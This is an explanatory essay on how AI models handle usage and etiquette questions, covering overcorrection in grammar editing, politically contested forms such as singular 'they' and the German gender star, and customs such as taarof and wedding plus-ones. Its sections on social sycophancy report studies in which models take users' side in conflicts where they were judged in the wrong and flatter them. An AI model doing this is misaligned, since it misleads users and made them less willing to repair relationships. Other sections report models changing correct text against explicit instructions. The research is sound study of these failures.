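Users may not complain about such changes either. In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model. Compared with people who had no model, those who relied on it heavily felt that their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them. Participants chose how much to use the model, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that satisfaction ratings are a poor way to detect overcorrection.

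A more direct test is to give a model text without errors. *CLFEC* (2026), a study of Chinese professional writing, includes such passages. In one set-up that used retrieval, DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.154 edits per 100 characters in them, more than the 0.72 needed in passages that mixed language and factual errors.

Clear instructions make models less likely to change correct text. *Exploring the Feasibility of Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction with a Single LLM* (Wisniewski, Solarski and Nowakowski, 2025) tested 17 small models on a mixture of correct and incorrect sentences in four languages. It scored them from 0 to 1 on whether they left the correct sentences, and only those, unchanged. In English, the average was 0.12 when the models were told just to edit for mistakes. It rose to 0.28 when they were told to return only the corrected text, because any added comment had counted as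 a change. It reached 0.34 when they were also told to make minimal changes and to return correct text as it was.

### When the human corrector is stricter

Counting overcorrections requires deciding which of the original wordings were acceptable, and people disagree about that. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová et al., 2026) tested models on 1,284 uses of *in*, *on* and *at* from recorded interviews with advanced learners of English whose first language was Spanish. A human annotator had already corrected the prepositions that seemed wrong. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, agreed with the annotator 93.61% of the time, which leaves about 82 disagreements.

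Clear mistakes by either the model or the annotator were rare. The model often accepted a preposition that the annotator had rejected, as in *I have been in Belfast* and *buy something in McDonald's*, which are both fine in some contexts. Some of the annotator's corrections reflected only regional differences or matters of style, such as changing *a tour in the centre of Europe* to *a tour around the centre of Europe*. These were overcorrections by this section's definition, but the model's score counts leaving the text unchanged as a failure.

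The model was also too lenient at times. It left *go in a pub* and *spend so much time in reading a novel* uncorrected, though a learner would probably want to know about both. Tichý and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the original annotation, which had no detailed criteria for what to accept.

The task made restraint easier because the models judged one marked preposition at a time and could not rewrite the rest. An assistant could similarly judge each proposed change separately before making it. Its changes would still need checking, because when the team had models modernise the spelling of old texts in another task, the best model changed *Iuppyter* to *Jupiter* despite an explicit rule to leave proper names alone.

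Whether a form is acceptable also depends on the surrounding text. Hungarian has two forms for "I eat", the traditional *eszem* and the widespread *eszek*. In *Botchat*, Lanstyák (2026) used pairs like this to test whether Perplexity, ChatGPT and Gemini apply the same rule on every occasion (correctness) or choose the form that suits the situation (appropriateness). The 2024 test covered about 150 examples in 26 informal and 14 formal passages. The assistants were usually told to correct any errors in a passage without changing its style.

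When given only the sentence "I haven't eaten hot food for a week", all three chatbots changed *eszek* to *eszem*. In a chatty passage about a hiking trip, Perplexity kept *eszek*, ChatGPT changed it, and Gemini offered versions with each form. In a formal letter to a doctor, all three changed it every time. Lanstyák concludes that the chatbots mostly favour appropriateness when they have some context. They tend to prioritise correctness in isolated sentences and for strongly stigmatised forms, and they enforced spelling rules whatever the context.

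*Hungarológiai Évkönyv* (2024) prints the corrections in full, and some of them were wrong. One sentence used *laknák*, a stigmatised form of "I would live", to say "I'd rather live in a suburban flat". Two chatbots changed it to "we'd rather live" and the third to "they'd rather live". In another passage, the speaker complains about having no *zsozsó*, slang for money. Perplexity and ChatGPT replaced it with the word for "pocket money", and Gemini replaced it with *zsóföld*, which isn't a word.

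Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a single pasted sentence still gives the assistant very little evidence of the register, so the assistant should be more hesitant to change a variant there than in a full letter.

### The errors that a cautious editor leaves

An assistant can also change too little. A job applicant may lose an interview because of one mistake the assistant left in, whereas changing *whilst* to *while* would probably do the applicant no harm. People writing in a second language may especially want the assistant to catch every mistake.

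Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, show how large the trade-off can be. They distinguish minimal-edit correction, which fixes errors and keeps the writer's phrasing, from fluency correction, which may rewrite a text to make it sound native. They tested seven models on minimal-edit correction of learners' essays, with human corrections as the standard. For every 100 corrections that the annotators made, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 work out roughly as follows:

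| Instruction | Annotators' corrections made | Annotators' corrections missed | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix all errors | 51 | 49 | 38 |
| Make only minimal edits | 31 | 69 | 13 |
| Minimal edits, with examples and a list of error types | 41 | 59 | 21 |

Asking for minimal edits removed about two-thirds of the other changes, but also 20 corrections the model would otherwise have made. Some of the other changes will be good alternatives to what the annotator wrote, so the table overstates both the misses and the overcorrections.

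Researchers in this field usually rank systems with a score that weights precision (the share of a system's changes that are right) more heavily than recall (the share of errors it corrects). This suits a learner who wants to see only real mistakes better than it suits the job applicant, who would rather look through a few unnecessary suggestions than miss an error.

More detailed instructions can reduce the trade-off. The best prompt for Gemini 3.1 Pro listed what to fix and what to leave alone, and one of its examples deliberately needed no correction. Karpo and Chernodub also gave the model 15 sentences at a time, which led it to make fewer changes. Together, these changes raised precision on a separate test to 82%, from 53% with a simple request to fix errors one sentence at a time. Judging by the published scores, recall fell only from about 74% to 66%.

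A strict editor can leave only slightly more errors than a freer one. Wisniewski and colleagues compared the "strict" and "creative" versions of Karen, a small correction model. On English text, an automatic checker scored the strict version's output at 0.938 and the creative version's at 0.946, where 1 means no errors found. The strict version stayed closer to the original. The checker misses some kinds of error, though, so the real gap in errors may be larger.

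*Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) tests another approach, in which a model first overcorrects on purpose and a second step refines the result. The first step makes many correct changes along with the unnecessary ones, and it increased recall for every type of error in the test. But general models such as GPT-4o mini did worse than hoped at the second step, which suggests that choosing which changes to keep is harder than finding them.

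One simple way to sort corrections is to have the model correct the same text several times and keep only the changes that recur often enough, as in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026). This removes changes the model makes at random but not a consistent bias, so a model that always replaces *outwith* would still replace it.

An assistant can also search thoroughly but change little, by flagging doubtful cases for the user to decide. How many it should flag depends on how much harm a missed problem would do. In a job application, even a variant that only a few employers dislike is worth mentioning. A dozen such notes on a club notice would be tiresome, and might make the secretary wrongly believe that they write badly.

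## Usage disputes that are also political

Suppose the sports club's notice ends with "Pat Reid, Chairman". An assistant checking it could leave *Chairman* alone or suggest *Chair*, and either choice may strike some members as political. People often disagree about whether a gendered title, a pronoun or a name for a social group is good English, and about what it implies about the writer and the people it describes.

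Evidence that a usage is common does much less to settle these disputes than it does with *data is*. Someone who wants to replace *chairman* already knows that it's common, and may object to it partly for that reason. Learning that more people now write *they* for a named person is unlikely to change the mind of someone who dislikes it.

### Separating the facts from the values

An assistant can still report a good deal of fact, as long as it doesn't present the facts as an answer to the whole question:

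| Form | Facts an assistant can look up | What the facts leave open |
|---|---|---|
| *Casey said they would be late*, about one person | Who writes this, which style guides accept it, how readers react | Whether writers ought to use the pronouns a person asks for |
| *chairman* or *chair* | Which title the organisation and the holder use | Whether titles ought to show gender |
| German *Studenten* or *Student\*innen* ("students") | What the spelling rules and the user's employer say | Whether German ought to make women and non-binary people visible |
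| *autistic person* or *person with autism* | Which name most autistic people prefer | How far a writer ought to follow a group's majority |

Facts can also inform the value question without settling it. Watson, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing values about gendered language reform in LLMs’ revisions*, cite a 1973 study that found women are less likely to apply for a job when the advert uses masculine language. That is a good reason to avoid *chairman* when advertising the post, but a member can accept the finding and still want to keep the traditional title on notices.

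The most useful fact in choosing a group's name is often which name its members prefer. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) reports that 87% of autistic American adults in an earlier study preferred names like *autistic person* to names like *person with autism*. A corpus might suggest the opposite if doctors wrote most of its texts. The study's finding is a strong reason to write *autistic person* in a general article, but it doesn't cover people with other conditions. Somebody writing about one person can ask which name that person prefers.

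The same aim can lead to opposite advice in different languages. Reformers of English mostly want titles that hide gender, such as *chairperson*. In languages with grammatical gender, feminists often promote feminine forms instead, to make women visible. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) includes instructions for a Polish editing model to use these forms, so a female director called Kwiatkowska must be a *dyrektorka*, not a *dyrektor*. That is reasonable in a tool that people choose for this purpose, but a general proofreader that did the same without telling users would be taking a side in a political dispute.

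In French and Spanish, the masculine plural traditionally covers mixed groups, as in *les étudiants* and *los alumnos*. Some writers now prefer *les étudiant·es* and *les alumnes*, which the French and Spanish language academies reject. But the Swedish Academy's dictionary includes the Swedish pronoun *hen*. Denmark's language council has no power over *hen*, and Jensen adds that it can't make anyone give up *bestyrelsesformand* ("chairman of the board") either. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) warns against imposing one culture's forms on another. An assistant could easily do this by answering a Danish question according to Swedish or American practice.

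### Germany's dispute over the gender star

The gender star is the asterisk in *Student\*innen*, which joins the masculine and feminine forms and is meant to include non-binary people too. In 2026 it was disputed at Germany's Foreign Office. The previous minister, Annalena Baerbock of the Greens, had required documents to name people in both forms. Her successor, the Christian Democrat Johann Wadephul, revoked that rule, and in July kath.net's *Deutsches Auswärtiges Amt verzichtet auf Genderschreibweise* (2026) reported that the ministry was giving up gendered spelling. In October, Novinky's *Šéfky oddělení na německém ministerstvu sabotují spisy* described two department heads who were holding up documents that didn't give both forms.

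The ministry's policy then spread to the Goethe-Institut, which teaches German around the world. A new agreement with the ministry keeps gender stars out of the institute's official communications and teaching materials, according to Life.ru's *МИД Германии запретил гендерные звёздочки в материалах Института Гёте* (2026), which relays a report in Die Welt. The Green politician Agnieszka Brugger criticised the effort the ministry puts into policing its ban (*Grünen-Politikerin kritisiert Wadephuls Gender-Verbot*, 2026). A Der Spiegel survey of ministries, summarised on 3 December in *Ministerien handhaben Gendersprache sehr unterschiedlich* (2026), found that only the Foreign Office strictly monitors a ban.

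An assistant should therefore tell a teacher who asks about *Student\*innen* for a Goethe-Institut worksheet that the institute no longer allows it. That settles the question for the teacher, whatever anyone thinks of the star, but an official at another ministry needs a different answer.

Someone who isn't writing for an employer may want to know whether the gender star is correct German spelling. In *Episode 12. Kann Sprache gleichzeitig korrekt, barrierefrei und gendergerecht sein?*, a podcast with a member of the German spelling council, Großmann and Oktar (2026) conclude that gender-fair language is compatible with the spelling rules. But gender-fair language also includes ordinary pairs such as *Studentinnen und Studenten*, so an assistant should still check whether the rules allow the star itself.

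An assistant should also be careful about linking a usage to a political party. In 1991 the German parliament told the government to write draft laws in gender-neutral terms or to name both genders. According to *Shifting social norms as a driving force for linguistic change* (2024), the proposal came from the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies. The Social Democrats and the Greens abstained because they had wanted to go further.

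### What models chose when asked for "correct" language

A model's word choices can favor one political side even when it doesn't mention politics. In *Do language models practice what they preach?*, Watson, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether asking for "correct" language produces the word choices of one political camp. They used nine models released between 2020 and 2024: three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series, three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three versions of Meta's Llama.

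The test material came in two parts:

- 52 sets of role nouns, each with a neutral, a feminine and a masculine form, such as *congressperson*, *congresswoman* and *congressman*. The models had to complete sentences like "Casey is a ...". The GPT models got only 12 of the sets, because OpenAI withdrew access to the necessary data partway through.
- 40 sentences with a missing pronoun, such as "Hayden left ... computer on".

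The researchers combined every sentence with 40 first names. Half were gender-neutral, a quarter were feminine, like Emma, and a quarter were masculine, like David.

The models didn't write any answers. The researchers looked up how probable each model considered each form, and calculated the share that went to the neutral one:

> neutral share = probability of the neutral form ÷ combined probability of all the forms in the set

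For example, if a model gives *their* a probability of 0.1, *his* 0.3 and *her* 0.1, the neutral share is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2.

Each prompt stated an aim and then asked for the best word to complete the sentence. Some of the aims were to use language that was "correct", "natural", "grammatical" or had one of four similar qualities. Others were to sound progressive, liberal or conservative. A third group expressed political views without naming a camp, such as wanting to be inclusive or to avoid misgendering anyone on one side, and wanting to follow traditional values or avoid "overly PC language" on the other. For each sentence, the researchers checked whether the neutral share for "correct" and similar prompts was closer to the share for the progressive prompts or for the conservative ones:

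| | Compared with political labels | Compared with political views |
|---|---|---|
| Role nouns | Mixed results | Closer to conservative in almost all cases |
| Pronouns | Closer to conservative | Closer to conservative in almost all cases |

The pronoun results leave out two of the Flan-T5 models, which didn't use *they* more for progressive prompts than for conservative ones. Watson and colleagues suggest that role nouns gave mixed results because words like *firefighter* have become standard for people of all politics, while singular *they* is newer and less accepted.

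The researchers describe the overall pattern as a conservative bias, but the bias is weaker than that term suggests. The progressive prompts came close to requesting the neutral form, since a model that has to avoid misgendering Hayden should choose *their*. Prompts without such a hint will tend to produce results closer to the conservative end. The researchers attribute the results for political views largely to how much the progressive prompts raised the share of neutral forms. In addition, a quarter of the names were feminine and a quarter masculine, and most people of any politics would write *Emma left her computer on* if they knew nothing else about Emma.

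Asking the Llama models to sound progressive instead of conservative raised the share of singular *they* by only about 2 percentage points, so their usage being closer to one style than the other means little. For the newest GPT model in the test, the difference was 16 points.

The result still matters for a usage assistant. A user who asks for correct English and gets *congressman* will probably take the answer as a neutral fact about the language. They have no reason to suspect that asking for inclusive English would have produced *congressperson*.

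### Recommending one form and writing another

In a second experiment, Watson and colleagues tested whether models choose the same words when a prompt draws attention to language as when it doesn't. The simplest prompt was just a sentence, such as "Hayden left their computer on". Other prompts asked for the "most likely" or the "best" word, either to complete the sentence or to refer to Hayden. Some added that the model was choosing a pronoun, that Hayden uses *they*, or that the language should be gender-inclusive.

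The GPT and Llama models mostly gave neutral forms a larger share when the prompt drew more attention to word choice. But asking for a word "to refer to" Hayden tended to make *they* less likely, perhaps because it led the models to guess a gender from the name. The Flan-T5 models showed no clear pattern, and the larger ones weren't consistently better.

A model that switches to *they* on learning that Hayden uses it is responding sensibly to new information, not being inconsistent. The better evidence of inconsistency is that these models also tended to favour neutral forms when asked for the "best" word rather than the "most likely" one, although that wording has nothing to do with gender. An assistant with this tendency might recommend *chairperson* when a club secretary asks for advice, then write *chairman* in the minutes it drafts later. The researchers expected this because people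 do it too, but a user who has just taken the assistant's advice is unlikely to check for it.

### What newer models do

In the later study, Watson and colleagues found that models leaned towards neutral forms. They asked GPT-4o and three smaller models to revise 527 sentences from people's "About Me" web pages. They tested each sentence with a neutral, a feminine and a masculine role noun, and paired each version with nine introductions describing the writer, which made 14,229 prompts. The models removed gendered nouns more often than neutral ones and usually replaced them with something neutral.

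Small changes in the introduction affected the result. In one example, *fireman* stayed when the prompt only used the writer's pronouns, but became *firefighter* when the prompt stated what those pronouns were.

The models' explanations also varied with the noun being replaced. When they replaced a gendered noun with a different neutral wording, 29% of the explanations cited inclusiveness, compared with 6% when they replaced a neutral noun. For neutral nouns, they more often said that the original wasn't standard (11% against 6%) or didn't sound natural (8% against 4%). The models may therefore tell one user that *outdoorsman* isn't inclusive and another that *outdoorsperson* isn't natural, giving each an argument from one side of the dispute as editing advice.

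This shows that nobody should assume an assistant's bias is conservative. It doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the prompts asked for a revision rather than for "correct" language, and the study had no conservative or progressive prompts to compare with. The original comparison doesn't seem to have been repeated on the leading models of late 2026.

A preference for neutral nouns can also go against the wishes of the person being described. A trans woman who calls herself a *chairwoman* may be unhappy if an assistant calls her a *chairperson*.

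Models have become much better at using *they* when told to. In *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), Tang, Ding and colleagues stated a person's pronouns and asked models to fill a gap in the next sentence. GPT-4o used *they* and its other forms correctly 98.2% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 99.1%, whereas models in a 2023 study had averaged 31.0%. DeepSeek-V3 scored only 24.0%, but it also scored just 21.0% for *he*, so it probably had trouble with the task rather than with *they*. After seeing a few examples, it reached 99.7% for *they*. Progress is less even in German, where *GRUFF* (2026) found that models handle ordinary pronouns well but have mixed success with newly coined pronouns and gender-inclusive nouns.

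An assistant also has to recognise which *they* a user is asking about, because people object to some uses more than others. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, a study from November, distinguishes three:

- plural *they*, for a group
- generic singular *they*, for no one in particular, as in *any expert worth their salt*
- specific singular *they*, for one particular person, as in *Judith Butler defended their stance*

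Hartmann had 73 people and more than 40 language model set-ups sort 174 uses of *they* from Reddit into these types. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time. A majority vote among the annotators with some background in language was right 86.2% of the time, and only one person beat the model, with 95.7% on a smaller set. Kimi K3 did worst on the specific singular, though not significantly worse than the more accurate human annotators.

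So the best models can usually tell what *they* means, but a model could read it correctly and still tell a user that the usage is wrong. Hartmann's third type also includes *our lawyer and their trainees*, where the writer doesn't reveal the lawyer's gender. Much of the political argument is about the other case, in which a non-binary person has asked for *they*, so an assistant needs a finer distinction than this study tested.

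### Yes, no, or an account of the disagreement

Suppose a user asks whether it's correct to write *Casey said they would be late*, meaning that Casey would be late.

The best reason to answer with a plain yes is that Casey may have asked for *they*. In that case, the user only wants to write a sentence about a colleague, and a survey of the controversy would turn that colleague into a topic for debate. A yes is also well supported, since many competent writers use the form and, as Tang and colleagues note, it increasingly appears in American academic style guides such as those of the APA and MLA. But the user won't learn from a plain yes that other competent readers find the sentence ungrammatical or confusing, and some people will hear that answer as a claim that everyone ought to write this way.

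An assistant that answers with a plain "no" shows false certainty about current English, and in effect tells the user to call Casey *he* or *she*. Defenders of that answer can say that *they* has traditionally referred only to a plural or an unspecified person, and that calling the newer use "correct" passes off a social reform as grammar. This is partly right, because many people did adopt the form for moral reasons, but those reasons don't determine whether it is grammatical now.

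Describing the disagreement avoids both problems, but it can make a widely accepted form sound barely tolerable. It can also be biased. An assistant that explains the controversy every time someone asks about *they*, but never when someone asks about *chairman*, treats one side's words as political and the other's as normal. Testers would notice this only by comparing its answers to matched questions.

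The assistant can avoid most of this by answering the factual part as firmly as the evidence allows and leaving the value part to the user. If the user has already said that Casey uses *they*, "yes" is enough, perhaps with a note if the sentence is unclear. If the user asks whether people *should* have to use the pronouns others request, the question is openly about values, so developers' rules on political even-handedness apply.

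Pat Reid's notice is an easier case. The assistant should leave *Chairman* unchanged, because it is presumably the title that Reid or the club uses. If the club later advertises for a successor and asks for advice, the assistant can suggest *chair* and mention that some people find *chairman* off-putting in an advert.

### A sample answer on singular "they"

If the user hasn't said why *they* is in the sentence, the assistant could reply:

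> Yes, many careful writers use "they" for one named person, and major style guides accept it. Some readers still find it ungrammatical, and here it could also mean that several people would be late, so it would help to make clear from context that you mean only Casey. If Casey has asked for "they", Casey may take "he" or "she" as a refusal, while some readers may take "they" as a political statement. People disagree about what writers ought to do, and the choice is up to you.

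The answer gives supporters of the newer use a clear yes and an accurate account of what Casey might feel. It also acknowledges that objections exist, without suggesting that only ignorant or unkind people hold them. It hedges its predictions about Casey and about other readers equally.

A strict traditionalist will object to the answer's first word, but the assistant shouldn't drop it for the sake of balance, because it is true of current usage. A non-binary user writing their own staff profile doesn't need to hear that people disagree about their pronouns, so the assistant should leave out the second paragraph. If a user's publisher forbids the form, the assistant should mention that rule first.

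Vocabulary is a more persistent problem. The sample avoids *misgender* and *preferred pronouns*, because the first implies that using the wrong pronoun is an injury and the second annoys people who don't regard their pronouns as a preference. A longer answer would need a word for what the dispute is about, and there may not be one that both sides accept.

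## Questions of etiquette

Whether to write *they* for Casey is partly a question of manners, because Casey may mind. Users also ask assistants about manners directly. For example, a user whose partner isn't named on their invitation to a friend's wedding might want to know whether it's all right to ask to bring the partner.

Manners are norms, like the rules of grammar, but they differ in ways that affect the answer. Few are codified. An office worker in Denmark can look up the official comma rules, but no official body decides what a wedding guest may ask. Bad manners can also hurt someone. A shopper who dislikes *10 items or less* suffers very little, but a couple who have to turn down a friend's request may feel awful. The assistant therefore has to consider people who aren't in the conversation to give their side.

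The right thing to do also depends on the relationship and the place. A bride's sister can ask things that a colleague can't. Writers usually know which variety of English they are using, but guests may not know which customs their hosts follow.

Evidence about etiquette is also harder to find than evidence about usage. A corpus can show how often people write *data is*, but not how often guests ask to bring another person or how their hosts feel about it.

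### What etiquette authorities rely on

The Emily Post Institute, an American family business named after the author of a 1922 bestseller on etiquette, answers questions from the public much as a language advice service does. Daniel Post Senning, Post's great-great-grandson, explains how in Pomona College Magazine's *Manners for the 21st Century* (2015). If a question had a precedent, such as how to use a formal title, he and his cousins looked it up in the family's books. If it was about a relationship, they tested their advice against three principles:

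- Consideration: does the advice take account of everyone involved?
- Respect: does it recognise their worth?
- Honesty: could someone follow it sincerely?

Senning treats these principles as lasting and manners as specific to a time, place and culture. He would describe how to use a knife and fork much as Post did in 1922, while manners around communication change fastest. The family rewrites the book every five to seven years, and Senning mentions studying data from survey partners. The 2022 edition, reprinted in part in Literary Hub's *The Pulse of American Life*, also invites readers to write in about rules that may change, such as whether guests who decline a wedding invitation still owe the couple a present. The Emily Post Institute calls itself a "barometer" of North American etiquette rather than a dictator of it.

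It may be a slightly biased measure, since people who write to an etiquette publisher probably care more about etiquette than most. The three principles can also conflict. For example, consideration for the couple is a reason not to ask about a partner, but honesty is a reason to ask openly instead of dropping hints.

Debrett's is the best-known British authority on etiquette. According to *Manners still matter* (Forsdick, 2018), its book helped to establish formal etiquette for the upper classes, and its directory of titled families helped parents find suitable matches for their children. Debrett's now publishes an *A to Z of Modern Manners* and offers companies publicity campaigns about etiquette that draw on its "expertise, heritage and media impact". An assistant that finds a Debrett's ruling in a news story should check whether it came from a campaign that a company paid for.

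Rulings from either authority are useful evidence of what some people expect in one country at one time. An assistant should cite them with the place and date, as it would a usage guide, and shouldn't present them as binding.

### A taxi ride in Iran

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may say, "Be my guest this time." A foreign passenger might thank the driver and get out, but an Iranian would recognise the offer as a ritual and insist on paying. This is *taarof*, a system of politeness in which people make offers they expect others to refuse, decline things they would like, and play down compliments.

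Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, tested whether models can follow this custom. Their benchmark, TAAROFBENCH, contains 450 short role-plays. Each one gives a place, two roles, some background and an opening line, and the model replies as the other person. In 70% of them, Iranian custom calls for *taarof*. For example, an employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first. In the other 30%, *taarof* would be out of place. In one of these, a chief executive should accept a traditional tea that an employee has brought to a meeting, because refusing could seem disrespectful.

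The researchers took the expected behaviour from academic and cultural sources, and five native speakers reviewed the scenarios. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply met the expectation. It agreed with human judgments on 94% of the 50 replies the team checked by hand.

The team tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama trained further on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, 11 in each of three groups. One group consisted of heritage speakers, who typically learn a language from their family while living in a country where most people speak another. The table shows how often the replies met the expectation:

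| Who replied | *Taarof* expected | *Taarof* out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people who knew little about Iran. Their high scores in the last column don't show much understanding, because anyone who takes offers at face value will often be right when *taarof* is out of place. Native speakers missed the expected reply nearly a fifth of the time, so Iranians don't always agree on what to say.

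The models did much better in Persian. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6% on the scenarios that called for *taarof*. GPT-4o gained 33 points, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25, Llama 13 and Dorna 11. Deleting the words "in Iran" from the English scenarios made little difference to the three larger models, but Llama lost nearly 12 points. So the larger models seem to contain a good deal of information about *taarof* but to use little of it when an English prompt sets the scene in Iran. Tourists, who need the most help, are likely to ask in English and so to get worse answers.

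A polite tone does not guarantee good manners either. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of them did what Iranian custom required. The usual mistakes were accepting an offer immediately, simply saying thank you for a compliment, and making a request too directly.

Some replies gave the expected answer for the wrong reason. When a female colleague offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined, as *taarof* requires, but said that sharing food would be inappropriate in Iran "especially given our genders". In this scenario, the custom applies to both men and women. A user who received that explanation would behave correctly but come away with a false belief about Iranians.

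Including twelve examples in the prompt raised Llama's score on test scenarios where *taarof* was expected from 37.2% to 57.6%. Training it on pairs of better and worse replies raised the score to 79.5%, close to that of native speakers. But this training covered only one custom, and users will ask an assistant about thousands.

These models are old, and newer ones may do better. The test also measured how models behave in a role-play, and a model that accepts the free taxi ride there might still explain *taarof* well to a user who asks what the driver meant.

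Tests that cover more cultures have found similar weaknesses. Gohari Sadr and colleagues cite several benchmarks where even advanced models had trouble with non-Western norms, among them NormAd-Eti, which covers etiquette from many countries. They add that most such benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which may show that a model recognises a custom but not that it would apply it.

### Are models too direct?

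Gohari Sadr and colleagues attribute the low scores to a bias towards "Western-style directness". For English, though, there is evidence that models are too indirect. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) had people and three models give feedback on performances such as a piano piece. The models hedged more and were less direct than people, even where people preferred to build rapport, for instance with a compliment. In a multiple-choice version, people whose only goal was to be informative about a poor performance often chose "was bad", while models sometimes chose softer wording.

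A model can therefore be too cautious when criticising a friend's piano playing and take a taxi driver's offer of a free ride too literally. Using one learned style of politeness everywhere could explain both mistakes, but neither study tested this. The evidence that models generally default to English-speaking directness is weak, and telling an assistant to be more indirect wouldn't teach it when to insist on paying. English speakers may not mind the hedging, since raters in the feedback study preferred the models' feedback to people's in 66% of comparisons.

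### Siding with the person who asks

Questions about manners often come out of a quarrel, and the assistant hears only one side. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines its title phrase as a model's tendency to protect a user's "face", the self-image the user wants to keep up, when the user needs to hear something else. In one example, someone couldn't find a bin in a park, left bags of rubbish on a tree branch and asked whether that was wrong. GPT-4o said it wasn't and called the intention to clean up "commendable". A human respondent pointed out that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home.

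This example comes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. A larger study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 models on 2,000 posts whose posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Across the whole study, which also covered general requests for advice and descriptions of harmful acts, they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

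To test how this affects users, the same researchers had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with one of two versions of a model. One version took the user's side about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the other didn't. People who talked to the first version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts. People also rated the flattering replies as better, and said they were 13% more likely to come back for advice. As with the Dutch language assistant, the answers people prefer may not be the best ones for them.

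The experiments compared approval only with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from the critical replies making people doubt themselves. The researchers left out neutral replies because participants often took them as approval. An assistant that simply describes the range of opinion on a point of etiquette may be misread in the same way, since a user who hopes to be in the right may hear "people disagree" as "you're fine". The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which an assistant can easily add.

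Newer models still have this problem. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four models 1,000 conflicts in two versions, one told by each party. In one conflict, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. The models could only answer that the person asking was or wasn't in the wrong. The table shows how often they cleared both parties, first through the interface that software developers use and then in the ordinary chat app:

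| Model | Developers' interface | Chat app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Clearing both parties isn't always inconsistent. A mother may be entitled to an evening out and her child entitled to feel annoyed, but the models had no way to express this. The figures therefore probably overstate how often the models flattered people. That can't explain why three of the models cleared both parties much more often in the app, because the conflicts were the same. Klem and Peters suspect that instructions to be warm and supportive play a part, though their study couldn't identify the cause.

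### Answering the wedding guest

An assistant can answer a question about manners in four steps:

1. Work out whose reaction matters.
2. Say what those people probably expect, and how much expectations vary.
3. Recommend something that will do little harm if the guess about them is wrong.
4. Say what would change the advice.

This advice is conditional and gives extra weight to the people who have to deal with the result. In the wedding guest's case, that is mainly the couple, who must pay for the meal and find another seat.

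Advisers disagree about whether a wedding guest may ask to bring a date. The Emily Post Institute's *How to Handle Missing or Extra RSVPs* says it is impolite to ask and even worse to assume that you can bring one. *Wediquette Wednesday*, a column on a New Orleans website, makes an exception for guests who have recently got engaged or moved in with their partner. *Wedding Etiquette*, from the British catering firm Dine, quotes an adviser who recommends asking politely when you reply if you aren't sure whether the invitation includes your partner.

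But they agree that a guest shouldn't turn up with someone who isn't on the invitation, and that the couple are free to say no. William Hanson's *7 Vital Wedding Guest Etiquette Rules* explains that an invitation to "Mr James South" doesn't cover whoever he is currently seeing, and that a guest who insists forces the hosts to refuse in person. An assistant can be firm about these points even though it is contested whether a guest may ask to bring someone.

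Vogue Scandinavia's *Wedding plus one etiquette* reports that the Emily Post family's wedding book gives hosts different advice. If they learn that a guest has a new partner, they should do what they can to include that person. This is compatible with the rule that guests shouldn't ask to bring someone, because each rule requires one side to make things easier for the other. An assistant could easily misuse the rules by telling the guest that good hosts include partners and telling the hosts that good guests don't ask. Both sides would then feel vindicated without learning what they ought to do themselves.

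The best advice depends on whether the hosts know about the guest's partner. Debrett's *Names on Wedding Invitations* puts both names on the invitation when an unmarried couple are in an established relationship. If the hosts follow that custom and know about the partner, the missing name is probably deliberate, and asking would only make them explain themselves. If they don't know, they might be glad to hear. A written message is less risky than asking face to face, because it gives them time to decide and makes it easier to refuse.

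The assistant could reply:

> The invitation is just for you, so your partner can come only if the couple agree. If they already know you're together, I wouldn't ask, because they may be short of space and would have to turn you down. If they might not know it's serious, you could send one short message: "Sam and I have moved in together since I last saw you. Is the invitation only for me? It's completely fine if so." Some people think even that is rude, so I'd only send it to close friends. If they say no, I wouldn't ask again.

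The user may reply that the invitation says "and guest", in which case they don't need to ask. The advice would also change if the wedding were somewhere with different customs, because these advisers write mainly for British and American readers. At an Iranian wedding, even "Of course, bring anyone you like!" might be *taarof*, a polite offer not meant literally, and the user would do better to check with someone who knows the family.

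Suppose one of the couple then shows the same assistant the message from Sam's partner and asks whether it was rude. To be consistent, the assistant would say that some people would find it rude, but that it was a reasonable question from a close friend and left the couple free to refuse. If they have no room, they can say no without being rude either.

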